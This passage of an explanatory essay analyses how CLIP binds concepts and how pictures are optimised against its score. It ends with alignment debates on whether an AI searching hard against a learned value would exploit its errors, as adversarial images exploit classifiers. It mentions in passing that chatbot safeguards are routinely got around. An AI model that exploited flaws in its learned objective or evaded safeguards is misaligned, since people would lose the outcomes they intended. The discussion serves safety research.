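The difference between women and men could come partly from the filter too. Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, found that three common filters wrongly flagged women more often than men, even in scenes of daily life. In *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (2023), Stable Diffusion's filter flagged 36 of 4,614 generated pictures. A disproportionate share of these came from captions about women, and it was unclear whether the generator or the filter was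 responsible.

A biased filter can't easily explain why the results differ between training sets, though. The same filter was used on the pictures from all three models, yet the share for women's names fell from 66.2% to 17.2% while the share for men's names barely changed. The most likely reason is the training data. Kazemi and colleagues conclude that OpenAI's collection probably contains a lot of sexual material, but nobody outside the company can check.

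They also compared the names' embeddings with those of 11,913 words. For the woman whose name led to the most flagged pictures, the nearest words included many sexual ones. The lists for two men contained swear words but fewer sexual terms. This is better evidence of an association inside CLIP than the flagged pictures are, because the comparison involves neither a search nor a filter. The association matters for image generators that use CLIP's text encoder to process prompts.

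The same method is less convincing for the landscape. The words nearest to the prompt were harmless, such as "scenic" and "mountains", but those nearest to the inverted picture were mostly slurs and obscenities. None of them related to landscapes, which is odd for a picture optimized to match a landscape prompt. Several ended in "head", and the word list included collections of obscenities, so the picture may simply have been close to strange compound words. Including equally rare but harmless compounds would have helped test this explanation.

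### A big kitten and a small dog

For the prompt "A big dog chasing a small kitten", the inversion showed a big kitten chasing a small dog. This error resembles DALL-E 2's tendency to swap the colours of two objects.

One picture can't show that CLIP scores the wrong arrangement higher. If both arrangements score the same, a search should produce the wrong one about half the time. This search may also have got stuck after the first 900 steps fixed which shape was larger. Tests that compare CLIP's scores for different captions of an existing picture avoid both problems.

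### Purple lemons

Yamada, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *When are Lemons Purple?*, placed photographs of two different fruits or vegetables side by side and tested which colour CLIP assigned to one of them. A typical prompt was "In this picture, the color of the lemon is", followed by red, yellow, purple, green or orange. When the picture showed a single object, CLIP chose the right colour 92.9% of the time. When it showed two, CLIP chose the colour of the other object 93.2% of the time, such as purple for a lemon beside an aubergine, and the right colour only 1.1% of the time.

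CLIP did worse than guessing, which would have been right 20% of the time, so it wasn't just failing to tell which colour belonged to which object. Yamada and colleagues explain the error by how much of the picture the words cover. "Lemon" already implies yellow, so "yellow lemon" describes only the lemon, while "purple lemon" also covers the aubergine.

The geometry makes this concrete. Suppose "lemon" and "yellow" point in one direction $e_1$, and "aubergine" and "purple" point in another direction $e_2$ at right angles to it. If CLIP simply adds directions and rescales the result to length one, the cosines are

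$$\frac{e_1+e_2}{\sqrt2}\cdot e_1 \approx 0.71 \;\;\text{(yellow lemon)}, \qquad \frac{e_1+e_2}{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{e_1+e_2}{\sqrt2} = 1 \;\;\text{(purple lemon)}$$

The left-hand vector in each product represents the picture of the two objects, and the wrong caption matches it perfectly. Conversely, a search for "a purple lemon" might raise its score by drawing an aubergine next to a yellow lemon, much as CLIPDraw added joggers to "Fast Food".

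Yamada and colleagues also tested CLIP on fruit in unnatural colours, such as a red lemon beside a green aubergine. CLIP chose the right colour 43.6% of the time and the other object's colour 51.7% of the time. The explanation predicts this, because the names no longer imply the colours.

The size of the image encoder made little difference. Of nine CLIP models, the best got the colour right 12.1% of the time. How a model combined the picture with the text mattered more. BLIP can either compare embeddings, as CLIP does, or write a caption word by word. It got 8.6% right by comparing embeddings and 43.8% by writing captions. OFA, a model trained only to write its answers, got 85.5% right.

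Splitting a long caption into phrases doesn't avoid the problem, since "yellow lemon" is already a single phrase. *ABE-CLIP* (2025) makes the same point about methods that score each phrase separately and add up the scores.

### Horses and grass

*When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether CLIP could match photographs of everyday scenes to the correct caption. Some tests swapped the things in a relation, as in "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". Others swapped their properties, as in "the crouched cat and the open door" and "the open cat and the crouched door". CLIP chose correctly in 63% of 23,937 tests of relations and 62% of 28,748 tests of properties, where guessing gives 50%.

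In another test, CLIP had to pick the original caption from five versions, four with the words reordered. It succeeded 46% of the time on one collection of photographs and 59% on another, compared with 20% for guessing. A true bag-of-words model would give every order the same score, so the term isn't strictly accurate for CLIP. CLIP does respond to word order, but not reliably enough to distinguish a verb's subject from its object.

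Some of this success may not depend on the picture. People can reject "the grass is eating the horse" without seeing a photograph, and CLIP's text encoder may place such odd sentences further from pictures in general. SugarCrepe, a later test, uses wrong captions that are fluent and sensible. Koishigarina and colleagues report that CLIP also gets 62% right when these captions swap parts of a sentence.

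Yuksekgonul and colleagues also showed why ordinary training doesn't correct the fault. They shuffled all the words in every caption, or cut every photograph into nine pieces and rearranged them. Most models could still match pictures with captions almost as well as before. CLIP is trained on this kind of matching, so it can succeed without learning much about order.

They then trained CLIP further with a wrong, reordered version of each caption in every batch, along with photographs that closely resembled the right one. Accuracy rose from 63% to 81% on relations and from 62% to 71% on properties. It also rose to 86% and 91% on the two word-order tests, but these used the same kinds of reordering as the training.

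### What the comparison loses

Koishigarina and colleagues reply that each embedding contains this information but the score does not use it, as their classifiers and added matrix showed. On this view, the picture and caption encoders may well both distinguish a big dog from a big kitten, but the cosine between their embeddings does not.

They tested whether classifiers could do so well without binding by training encoders to record which colours were present without linking them to objects. A classifier could still name a given object's colour 66% of the time from these picture embeddings and 85% of the time from the caption embeddings, compared with 12% by guessing. With CLIP's own embeddings, the figures were 96% and 100%. CLIP's lead is clear for pictures, but its caption result is less impressive because a classifier can reach 85% without binding.

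A second experiment used a puzzle from psychology, in which the task is to tell whether a picture of many green spheres and red cubes also contains a red sphere. Listing the colours and shapes in the picture doesn't help, because red and spheres are present either way. A classifier trained on CLIP's picture embeddings was right more than 80% of the time with up to 35 objects, but choosing between captions by cosine similarity was no better than guessing.

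The two encoders seem to store the information in different directions. Koishigarina and colleagues found that the weights of the classifiers for pictures and those for captions had a cosine similarity of between 0.09 and 0.20. This rose to between 0.65 and 0.78 after the matrix transformed the caption embeddings.

The matrix helps less consistently on photographs than on computer-generated scenes. It raised accuracy from 63% to 82% on relations and from 62% to 74% on SugarCrepe's swaps, but only from 63% to 69% on properties. Inverting "A big dog chasing a small kitten" with the matrix applied would test whether it also corrects the pictures, as removing spelling from the score did for rendered text.

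### Objects that follow no rule

The same group, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), found in *How can embedding models bind concepts?* that the embedding of a scene with two objects is roughly the sum of one vector for each object. When they subtracted one object's vector and added another's, the result behaved like the embedding of a scene with the first object replaced by the second.

Such a sum can record binding only if the vector for a red cube is more than "red" plus "cube". Otherwise, a red cube with a blue sphere would have the same embedding as a blue cube with a red sphere, because both contain the same four parts. One solution is to add a product, as in this simplified version of a formula that Uselis and colleagues tested:

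$$o(\text{red},\text{cube}) = u_{\text{red}} + u_{\text{cube}} + v_{\text{red}}\odot v_{\text{cube}}$$

Here $u$ and $v$ are vectors for each colour and shape, and $\odot$ multiplies them entry by entry. The embeddings of the two scenes then differ by

$$(v_{\text{red}}-v_{\text{blue}})\odot(v_{\text{cube}}-v_{\text{sphere}})$$

This is generally not zero, so the embedding records which colour goes with which shape. The same formula works for new combinations if the model has learned each colour and shape separately.

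CLIP does not seem to follow any such rule. Uselis and colleagues trained small networks to predict CLIP's embeddings from lists of colours and shapes, then tested them on objects left out of the training data. The predicted embeddings usually contained the right colours and shapes, but those for images had the right combinations less than 20% of the time. CLIP appears to have a separate vector for each kind of object, with no simple pattern that its two encoders could share.

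This qualifies the earlier reply. The added matrix can align the encoders for combinations it has learned from, but Koishigarina and colleagues note that their test did not measure how well it handles new ones. If CLIP's vectors follow no common rule, the matrix may fail on new combinations.

Uselis and colleagues also trained pairs of encoders from scratch on artificial scenes of up to two objects, comparing the embeddings by cosine similarity as CLIP does. These models could learn to bind, but with 400 possible objects, they had to be trained on about half to recognise the rest reliably. With 125,000, accuracy on unseen objects jumped from below chance to nearly perfect as the share used in training rose from 30% to 40%. Models that recognised unseen objects well also tended to fit the product rule.

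The result counts against Kang and colleagues' claim that such an embedding space can't represent binding, though it doesn't address their claims about spatial relations and negation. It also doesn't show that web data would be enough. The main experiments used lists of symbols instead of pictures, and the training matched each scene directly with its objects and properties. Web captions mention only some of what a picture shows, and they rarely cover combinations as evenly as the artificial scenes did.

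## Recognisable pictures from CLIP without a trained generator

In the inversions by Kazemi and colleagues, the large shapes formed in the first 900 steps and finer detail came later. *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (Fort and Whitaker, 2025) describes a search that adjusts coarse and fine detail at the same time. It uses no trained generator and leaves CLIP's weights unchanged, yet many of the published pictures are easy to recognise. Fort had shown in 2021 that tiny pixel changes could make CLIP classify a picture of an airplane as a frog. Fort and Whitaker argue that CLIP and similar models have had powerful generative abilities all along.

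### A picture made of layers

The method builds the picture from layers of different sizes, from a single pixel up to 224 by 224:

$$x=\sum_{r}\mathrm{up}_{224}(P_r)$$

Here $P_r$ is a layer of $r$ by $r$ pixels, and $\mathrm{up}_{224}$ enlarges it to full size. The smallest layer sets the overall colour, the next few add large blobs, and the largest can change every pixel separately. The search takes 100 steps. At each step, the program makes 32 copies of the picture, shifts each by up to 56 pixels (a quarter of the picture's width) and adds random noise. It scores the copies with three CLIP models and uses the gradient to adjust all the layers together.

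The largest layer could draw any picture by itself, so the layers don't rule any out. If Direct Ascent Synthesis uses every layer size from 1 to 224, it adjusts about 11.3 million numbers, 75 times as many as the picture has colour values, whereas CLIPDraw restricted its search to a few thousand. The benefit of Direct Ascent Synthesis comes from how each step divides the change among the layers.

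A 4 by 4 pixel picture with layers of 1, 4 and 16 pixels shows the effect. Suppose the score's slope has the same size $g$ at every pixel, and each number in the layers moves by its own slope times a step size $\eta$.

- If brightening any pixel raises the score, the single-pixel layer has a slope of $16g$, because it affects all 16 pixels. Each number in the middle layer affects four pixels and has a slope of $4g$. Every pixel therefore brightens by $16\eta g+4\eta g+\eta g=21\eta g$.
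- If the slopes alternate between plus and minus like a chessboard, they cancel in the two coarse layers. Only the finest layer moves, and each pixel changes by $\eta g$.

The uniform change grows 21 times as fast as the chessboard. In general, if $g$ is the gradient for all the pixels and the matrix $U_r$ enlarges layer $r$, one step changes the picture by

$$\Delta x=\eta\sum_r U_rU_r^{\top}g$$

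The tiny changes that make an airplane score as a frog probably resemble the chessboard more than the uniform change, so they mostly cancel in the coarse layers. They can still build up in the finest layers, but a large shape that raises the score builds up much faster. The random shifts weaken fine patterns further, for the same reason as in AugCLIP.

Fort and Whitaker's ablation, which removes parts of the method, fits this account. They report that an ordinary pixel search produces adversarial patterns, while the layered search produces recognisable pictures. They compare example pictures, so the ablation doesn't show how often removing each part changes the result.

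They also report that the pictures have a spectrum like that of photographs, in which power falls as the inverse square of spatial frequency. This is weak evidence about CLIP, because the layers would produce mostly coarse patterns even if the gradient were random. Running the same search on a CLIP model with random weights would show how much of the spectrum comes from the layers.

### Help from prompts and from the choice of models

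The layers did not solve every problem, so Fort and Whitaker also used negative prompts. One was "Optical Character Recognition", software that reads text in pictures, which they used to discourage written words. CLIP gives high scores to rendered text because captions often repeat it, and large letters are coarse shapes that survive shifts and noise. Another negative prompt, "multiple exposure", discouraged overlapping copies of the subject. Adding style words to the main prompt helped control how the pictures looked.

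Some CLIP models worked badly as guides, and Fort and Whitaker found no clear reason. This makes it harder to generalise from the models that worked, although a failed search doesn't prove that a model lacks the relevant knowledge.

Most of the evidence is selected pictures, and the study has no human ratings, so it gives no success rates like those Colton and colleagues measured for Big Sleep.

### Retraining CLIP to resist tiny changes

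Another way to get recognisable pictures from a pixel search is to change the network that scores them. Ganz and Elad (2023), in *CLIPAG*, trained CLIP's image encoder further on adversarial images and kept the text encoder fixed. With $f_\theta$ for the image encoder, $g$ for the text encoder and $t$ for the caption of picture $x$, the aim is

$$\min_\theta\sum_{(x,t)}\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le 1.5}\Big[1-\cos\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,g(t)\big)\Big]$$

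For each picture, the program takes five gradient steps to find a small change $\delta$ that makes the picture match its caption less well. It then adjusts the encoder so that the altered picture matches the caption again. The limit of 1.5 applies to the length of the whole change and corresponds to about 1/255 per colour value.

For such small changes, the score is nearly linear, so the worst change lowers the cosine by about 1.5 times the length of its gradient. The training is therefore much like ordinary training with a penalty on large gradients. In the earlier invented example, each of the 150,528 slopes was 0.0002 in size, which gives a gradient of length 0.078 and a penalty of 0.116. Training can remove most of this penalty by making the encoder respond less to fine patterns that contribute little to matching captions.

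The gradients of ordinary CLIP look like meaningless blocks and speckle. After the retraining, they resemble what the text describes. Researchers had already seen this effect in image classifiers trained against adversarial images, and Ganz and Elad showed that it also happens in CLIP.

The new encoder was tested in CLIPDraw with 100 prompts written by ChatGPT. For each drawing, a separate CLIP model, ViT-H/14, had to pick the right prompt from all 100.

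| Encoder guiding CLIPDraw | Right prompt, no augmentation | Right prompt, with augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 1% | 70% |
| CLIPAG | 32% | 72% |

Augmentation helped ordinary CLIP more than retraining did. Adding retraining to augmentation made little further difference according to this judge, though a second CLIP model's success rate rose from 31% to 52%.

CLIPAG can also guide a search over raw pixels. Ganz and Elad fitted a simple statistical model to photographs of 16 by 16 pixels, drew many blurry images from it and started the search from the one that best matched the prompt. The search took 1,000 steps and used augmented copies of the image but no smoothness penalty. It also produced meaningful pictures when it started from random noise.

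CLIPAG's pictures had an FID of 42.3 (lower is better) on 30,000 captions of everyday photographs, compared with 27.5 for DALL-E and 12.2 for GLIDE. CLIPAG had about 150 million parameters, while DALL-E had 12 billion. Many of CLIPAG's pictures looked like cartoons, and some contained attempts at words from the prompt, such as "fiesta", "town" and "tower". Training CLIP against tiny changes to images evidently doesn't stop it from giving higher scores to pictures with written words, which fits the view that it learned to do this from captions.

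The encoder's design also affected the pictures. A version with smaller patches left visible flaws, and a convolutional network produced more saturated colours.

Ganz and Elad acknowledge in their follow-up, *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP* (2024), that CLIPAG's pictures are often unrealistic and depend heavily on augmentation. For a larger CLIPAG model, FID was 47.6 with augmentation and 82.0 without. They therefore added a second kind of training, which searches for pictures that the current encoder scores highly for a caption, then trains the encoder to score them lower than the real photograph. The same large network then reached an FID of 26.7 without augmentation.

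This retraining resembles the 2014 experiment that retrained classifiers on pictures that had fooled them. It also made the score much harder to inflate. Changes of at most 2/255 raised ordinary CLIP's average score for pictures of pure noise from 0.203 to 0.304, about the same as its score for successful edits by a good image editor (0.303). The retrained model's score for noise rose only from 0.091 to 0.096.

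The retrained model's pictures also scored higher than those of Stable Diffusion 2 on an automatic test of colour binding (0.57 against 0.51), but lower on the positions of objects (0.08 against 0.13). *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* found a similar weakness when it inverted the embedding of one picture from several random starts. The results kept the content, but some were mirror images, which suggests that the embedding records left and right only weakly.

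However, a recognisable gradient doesn't prove that a model resists adversarial images. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) proposed a defence that combines a classifier's responses at several resolutions. Attacks on it produced patterns resembling the target class, but *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024) reported that the defence was not robust. Fort replied in January 2025, in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, that the attacks had exceeded the agreed limit by up to 20 times. Fort found that the defence kept some robustness when the correct limit was used.

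CLIPAG's pictures are evidence about the retrained model rather than ordinary CLIP, because the retraining changed which pictures score highly. Direct Ascent Synthesis changes only the search method, so its pictures are more direct evidence of what ordinary CLIP learned.

### Pictures from the layers of Gemma 3

In January 2026, Fort and three colleagues used the layered search on Gemma 3 4B, a Google language model that can also process pictures (Wybitul, Rando and colleagues, 2026, *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*). An image encoder turns a picture into a vector for each patch, and these vectors pass through the language model's 34 layers in the same way as the vectors for words. The team wanted to find the layer at which a picture of Jupiter and the word "Jupiter" start to have similar vectors.

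For a word $w$ and layer $\ell$, the target was

$$v_\ell(w)=a_\ell(w)-\frac{1}{100}\sum_{b}a_\ell(b)$$

where $a_\ell(w)$ is the word's vector at that layer and the sum runs over 100 unrelated words. Subtracting their average removes what all words have in common. The search then adjusted a picture so that a weighted average of its patch vectors pointed in the same direction as the target. The weights favoured patches near the centre, which encouraged a single central object.

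Wybitul and colleagues made pictures for more than 100 words at layers 1, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30. They showed each one to GPT-5 and asked a question such as "What animal is in the image if you had to guess?" GPT-5 answered ten times, and a smaller model checked whether the answers named the target.

At layer 1, GPT-5 recognised more than 50% of the animals, about 70% of the seasons, 50% of the activities and 30% of the celebrations. Guessing among four seasons would be right 25% of the time, so the figure for seasons is less impressive than it looks. GPT-5 recognised almost no famous people or nationalities at any layer. When the question didn't mention the category, it did reliably well only on animals, recognising about 45%.

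Many pictures contained the written word instead of the thing it names. Wybitul and colleagues did not count these pictures, but found that successes with objects and cities in the harder test often involved text. They suggest that the model can read words in pictures from layer 1. However, every picture passes through the whole image encoder before layer 1, so the encoder may be what reads the words. Gemma 3's encoder is a version of SigLIP, which was trained to match pictures with captions. This makes the early agreement less surprising, although SigLIP was trained with a different text encoder.

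Recognition fell to almost zero at layers 15 and 20. In Gemma's middle layers, the vectors for "apple" and "orange" were closer to those of white noise than to those of photographs of either fruit. Searching for the highest similarity could therefore lead away from a picture of an apple, so the failure may lie in the similarity measure rather than the search. Another model, InternVL 3 8B, did not have this problem, and its pictures of animals stayed recognisable in the middle layers.

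GPT-5 also recognised many pictures that people would not easily recognise. Wybitul and colleagues consider this enough to show that the vectors for words and pictures agree. GPT-5's recognition is weaker evidence that the pictures visibly show their subject, because the patterns Huang and colleagues found also misled chat models that the search had not used.

### How much comes from the image prior

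The layers, shifts and noise don't contain a dog or a castle, and they don't depend on the prompt. If Direct Ascent Synthesis draws a dog for one prompt and a castle for another, the difference must come from CLIP. To this extent, Fort and Whitaker are right that the knowledge was already in CLIP.

Generating pictures takes more than that, though. If CLIP were ideal, the probability of a picture given a prompt would be

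$$P(x\mid p)\;\propto\;P(x)\,e^{\,s\cos(f(x),\,g(p))}$$

CLIP supplies the second factor, which measures how well the picture fits the prompt, but it has not learned $P(x)$, how likely the picture is regardless of the prompt. The layers are a crude substitute for $P(x)$ because they make smooth pictures easier to reach. The decoder by Ramesh and colleagues learned a much more detailed substitute from real pictures.

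Such a prior, like a trained generator, can either help the search find pictures that CLIP already scores highly or hide a fault in CLIP.

D'Orazio, Briglia and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Inversion Turns CLIP into a Decoder*, found evidence of both. A small network calculates each pixel's colour from its coordinates, and the search adjusts this network from coarse detail to fine over 400 steps. The full method also uses photographs. It starts from a blurred photograph whose caption is close to the prompt, uses matched photographs and captions to move the prompt's embedding towards the picture embeddings, and keeps the result's embedding near those of similar photographs.

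Removing the coarse-to-fine schedule raised FID from 107.1 to 185.1 in a test on 1,000 captions, and lowered the mean cosine with the prompt from 0.388 to 0.305. The schedule thus made the pictures more realistic and also helped the search find higher scores. Removing the help from photographs had a different effect in a larger test, with 10,000 captions for the methods that leave CLIP unchanged:

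| Method | FID | Mean cosine with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Direct Ascent Synthesis, one CLIP model | 161.8 | 0.227 |
| Inversion by Kazemi and colleagues | 140.1 | 0.614 |
| Direct Ascent Synthesis, three CLIP models | 121.6 | 0.369 |
| D’Orazio and colleagues, without photographs | 92.7 | 0.469 |
| D’Orazio and colleagues, with photographs | 72.5 | 0.386 |
| CLIPAG | 42.3 | 0.347 |
| GLIDE | 12.2 | not given |

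Pictures made without photographs were less realistic but had higher CLIP scores. The method by Kazemi and colleagues had by far the highest CLIP score but a poor FID. Realistic pictures therefore don't consistently get higher CLIP scores. The higher scores for less realistic pictures are concept errors only if people judge the realistic ones to match the prompts better, which nobody tested here.

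The comparison has other weaknesses. D'Orazio and colleagues compared their own method with its rivals, and CLIPAG's figures come from its own larger test. The score of 0.227 for Direct Ascent Synthesis with one model looks doubtful, because the same method scored 0.381 on another set of captions. Still, the gap between FIDs of 121.6 and 12.2 is large enough to show that CLIP and the layers alone produce far less realistic images than a trained generator.

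Direct Ascent Synthesis also produces little variety. D'Orazio and colleagues ran it repeatedly on the same prompt and measured a pixel variance of 0.006 between the pictures, compared with 0.045 for their own method. A generator that samples from $P(x\mid p)$ should produce many different dogs for the prompt "a dog", while a search for the highest score may keep finding nearly the same one.

Another of their tests helps separate the effects of CLIP from those of the starting picture. They began with a blurred picture of a lake and searched for unrelated scenes, such as oranges in a bowl or a shop selling cupcakes. The requested subjects still appeared, but the lake influenced the arrangement and, more strongly, the colours. The subject of such a picture is therefore better evidence about CLIP than its arrangement or colours.

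The layers in Direct Ascent Synthesis favour smooth patterns and, unlike a trained generator, hold no learned information about fur. So if fur appears in one of the method's pictures of a dog, CLIP's score very likely rewarded it. A smooth background in the same picture may come from the layers alone.

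## What alignment researchers infer from these pictures about learned values

Alignment researchers study how to make AI systems pursue what people want. An AI might learn what people value from examples, as CLIP learned from captions what a dog looks like, and then search for the plan that scores highest. CLIP-guided synthesis does a similar search for pictures, and people can look at the result. If the picture with the highest score for "dog" shows a dog, a plan found in the same way might be good too, but if the picture is a white sheet with a few coloured dots, the plan might be just as far from what people wanted.

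Alignment researchers' discussion of what these pictures suggest about learned values is mostly in essays and comment threads, and is often about adversarial images in general. A participant in *Image generation and alignment*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, noted that little of the writing there dealt with image models.

### Why nearly right might not be enough

The pessimistic case goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about AI alignment. In his January 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, he argued that a future "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it reliably inherit human morals in detail. He worried that leaving out a single part of human values could ruin everything else. For example, a powerful AI that valued experiences but had no equivalent of boredom might fill the universe with copies of the one experience it rated highest.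 He had no objection to a galaxy of strange beings with incomprehensible aims.

*Complexity of value*, a page Yudkowsky last edited in 2016, separately claims that an AI that could learn nothing more from people would act acceptably only if its goals already contained a large amount of data.

Learning from data may solve the problem of leaving something out. In *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a 2024 essay, Zack M. Davis cites the researcher Katja Grace's observation that image generators have no trouble producing realistic faces. A programmer who wrote a face-drawing program by hand might leave out the nostrils, but a network trained on photographs includes them. Davis agrees that an AI is now less likely to make this kind of omission. But a learned function that judges almost every ordinary action correctly may still be wrong about the unusual actions that an enormous search turns up.

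A short calculation shows what such a search requires. Let $V(x)$ be how good an option really is, $S(x)$ its learned score, and $e$ the largest gap between the two among all the options the search can reach. If $x^{*}$ has the highest score and $x^{\circ}$ is really the best option, then

$$V(x^{*})\;\ge\; S(x^{*})-e\;\ge\; S(x^{\circ})-e\;\ge\; V(x^{\circ})-2e$$

If a score is never off by more than $e$, the option it ranks highest is at most $2e$ worse than the best one. Suppose the score is never off by more than 1 for ordinary plans, and the best of them is worth 90. A search among these plans will find one worth at least 88. If the search can also reach a strange plan that is worth nothing but scores 95, it will choose that plan, even though the score's average error has hardly changed. A score that leaves out boredom could fail in this way, because few ordinary lives consist of one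 experience repeated forever.

An image prior can make $e$ smaller by keeping the search away from strange pictures. It can also rule out the best one.

### Whether training can remove the errors

In a 2018 comment that Davis quotes, Yudkowsky predicted that networks trained by gradient descent would keep "weird squiggles", errors like those that adversarial images expose. Yudkowsky did not expect more computing power to remove them in time. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that classifying every slightly altered picture correctly probably takes a larger network and more data than classifying most pictures correctly. Christiano expected training on adversarial images to work with a large enough network and enough data.

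Davis leans towards Christiano, citing two experiments. Madry and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits to resist small changes. When they searched for larger changes that fooled it, the search turned a 9 into a 7 or a 4 by deleting part of the loop. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo trained classifiers of photographs in a similar way and altered pictures to change the classifiers' answers. The alterations also changed the answers of people who saw the pictures for up to 0.8 seconds, while random alterations of the same size did not. The distance between an original picture and its altered version was at most 30, while the distance between two ImageNet photographs is typically about 130.

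These results show that training can bring a network's categories closer to people's, at least near real photographs. A commenter on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* doubted that the method would extend to values. Developers have to decide in advance which changes an attacker may make, and they need to know the right answer for each altered example. They can do neither for an AI that can rearrange the world in any way. Asking people for the answers is slow, and people may make exploitable mistakes of their own.

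### Fort's "baby version" of alignment

In *Solving adversarial attacks in computer vision* (August 2024), Stanislav Fort proposed adversarial images as a test case for alignment. People can recognise a tortoise but can't write down how they do it, so developers train networks on labelled photographs instead. Fort expects developers will have to convey human values in a similarly indirect way.

Vision networks classify most photographs the way people do, even with a lot of random noise added. But Fort notes that a small, carefully chosen change to a picture can take a network from 80% confidence that it shows a tortoise to 99.999% confidence that it shows a tank.

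Such failures can be both very rare and very numerous. Suppose each of a picture's 150,528 colour values can move one small step up or down, giving about $10^{45{,}313}$ altered pictures. If one in $10^{1{,}000}$ of these fooled the network, random testing would never find one, but there would still be about $10^{44{,}313}$ for a gradient search to find. Fort therefore distinguishes static tests, which use a fixed set of examples, from dynamic tests, in which someone searches for failures.

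An experiment Davis describes shows how misleading static tests can be. Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to distinguish points on two concentric high-dimensional spheres, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. The network made no errors on 10 million random points, but its learned boundary crossed both spheres, so it would misclassify some points on each.

Fort argues that training on adversarial images only repairs such failures one by one, and that there are too many for this to work at scale. Fort compares this training to chatbot safeguards, which users routinely get around. The post also quotes the security researcher Nicholas Carlini, who told an AI safety workshop that researchers had written over 9,000 papers on adversarial attacks in ten years and "got nowhere". In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini presents the field's history as a warning to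 alignment researchers.

"Got nowhere" is an exaggeration, since Fort concedes that such training gives vision models some protection. Fort is hopeful because of the multi-resolution defence from *Ensemble everything everywhere*. The defence is inspired by biology and also combines predictions from several layers of the network. When an attack makes a network classify a dog as a car, its middle layers still respond mostly as they would to a dog. Fort reported robustness at or above the best previous results, using 100 to 1,000 times less computing power, but other researchers later disputed the defence's robustness.

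Fort also believes that researchers must solve the problem in vision on the way to solving alignment, but that doesn't follow from the analogy. Developers might avoid the problem by building AI systems that never search hard for the highest score. Even if researchers made a vision model robust, the same method might not work for values.

CLIP-guided pictures support Fort's worry in a way that deliberate attacks can't. An attacker wants the tortoise to score as a tank, but most people who searched with CLIP wanted a picture of their prompt and often got something else. An AI pursuing a learned value would be in much the same position as those people.

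### What the comparison with VQGAN-CLIP adds

Fort's method can also produce recognisable pictures from CLIP. A commenter on *Solving adversarial attacks in computer vision* pointed out that the method is nearly the same as VQGAN-CLIP, except that VQGAN-CLIP adjusts a latent instead of pixels.

The commenter added that VQGAN-CLIP's penalty on the squared size of the latent (an *L2 penalty*) acts like the limit that adversarial attacks place on the size of a change. To see why, let $Z^{*}$ be the latent that minimizes the CLIP loss plus the penalty, and let $Z$ be any latent that is no longer than $Z^{*}$. Then

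$$L_{\text{CLIP}}(Z^{*})+\lambda\lVert Z^{*}\rVert^2\;\le\; L_{\text{CLIP}}(Z)+\lambda\lVert Z\rVert^2\;\le\; L_{\text{CLIP}}(Z)+\lambda\lVert Z^{*}\rVert^2$$

Here $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. Subtracting the last term from both ends gives $L_{\text{CLIP}}(Z^{*})\le L_{\text{CLIP}}(Z)$. The search has therefore found the best latent within a certain distance of zero, as it would with a hard limit at that distance. As the commenter noted, the distance varies from case to case. When a prompt's score rises more steeply, the search can go further before the penalty stops it.

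An adversarial attack, however, usually has to stay close to a particular photograph, while VQGAN-CLIP's penalty keeps the latent close to zero, so the picture can change completely. The proof also assumes that the search finds the true minimum, which it may not.

The commenter also wondered whether anyone had tried shrinking and enlarging the picture as an augmentation, and suggested that VQGAN-CLIP's "cutouts" had a similar effect. Sloan (2021), in *The cutouts*, reproduces code from several CLIP programs that takes random crops of different sizes, rather than blacking out everything except one rectangle, as the commenter describes. CLIP accepts only one picture size, so the programs must shrink large crops and enlarge small ones. Shrinking a crop averages out its finest detail, which supports the commenter's suggestion.

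An earlier method, described in *CLIPig animal transfer* (2021), was even closer to Fort's approach. It starts with a picture 8 pixels wide and doubles its size several times, reaching 224 pixels halfway through the search. The stated aim was to get proper objects first, without raising the score through fine adversarial detail.

The comparison supports the view that ordinary CLIP contains usable concepts, and that a search can reveal them by settling the large shapes in an image first. It also weakens one piece of evidence for Fort's method, because people got recognisable pictures from CLIP in 2021 without making the model more robust.

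### Good concepts under a strong search

*Varieties of doom*, a November 2025 essay by jdp, uses CLIP-guided pictures as evidence that networks learn humanlike concepts. It notes that Ryan Murdock's technique drew on Chris Olah's work on feature visualization. If changing the prompt changes the picture to match, the text embedding must contain at least as much of the concept as the picture shows. This inference applies most directly to CLIP's score when the search uses no trained generator.

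Jdp doubts that the first highly capable AI systems will pursue something meaningless, but doesn't think good concepts are enough. Such a system might use *tree search*, which explores many branching sequences of actions and keeps the best, as chess programs do. The harder it searches for the outcome that best fits its representation of the goal, the more it exploits incidental features of that representation. Jdp proposes measuring how much optimization the representation can withstand, stopping before that point, and improving the representation before going further.

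GLIDE's results fit this account, since CLIP guidance made pictures match their captions better but raised the CLIP score by more than that improvement justified. Freiberger and colleagues optimized a single picture to get high CLIP scores for ten painting titles. If learned values had the same weakness, one worthless plan could score highly for kindness, fairness and happiness at once, and comparing the scores would not expose it.

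A more hopeful reading is that a modest prior, like the layers in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, is enough to fix this. Perhaps a general preference for ordinary plans could do the same for values, without anyone listing what makes a plan good.

The evidence supports only part of this. In the tests by D'Orazio and colleagues, some of the least realistic pictures had the highest CLIP scores, so the prior seems to work by keeping the search away from the maximum score. The developers of these methods could also look at each result and adjust the layers, augmentations and negative prompts until the pictures improved. Anyone tuning a prior on plans in the same way would need to be able to recognise a good plan.

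### When the score measures something else

A third position is that the CLIP score never measured the concept. Rohin Shah gave an early version of this view in the Alignment Newsletter, when he cautioned about the apple labelled "iPod". The same conclusion follows if CLIP scores a picture by how likely its caption is.

On this reading, a bad picture is weak evidence that CLIP lacks the concept. This supports the optimists, since an AI might likewise understand what people value even if optimizing for one particular score gives a terrible result.

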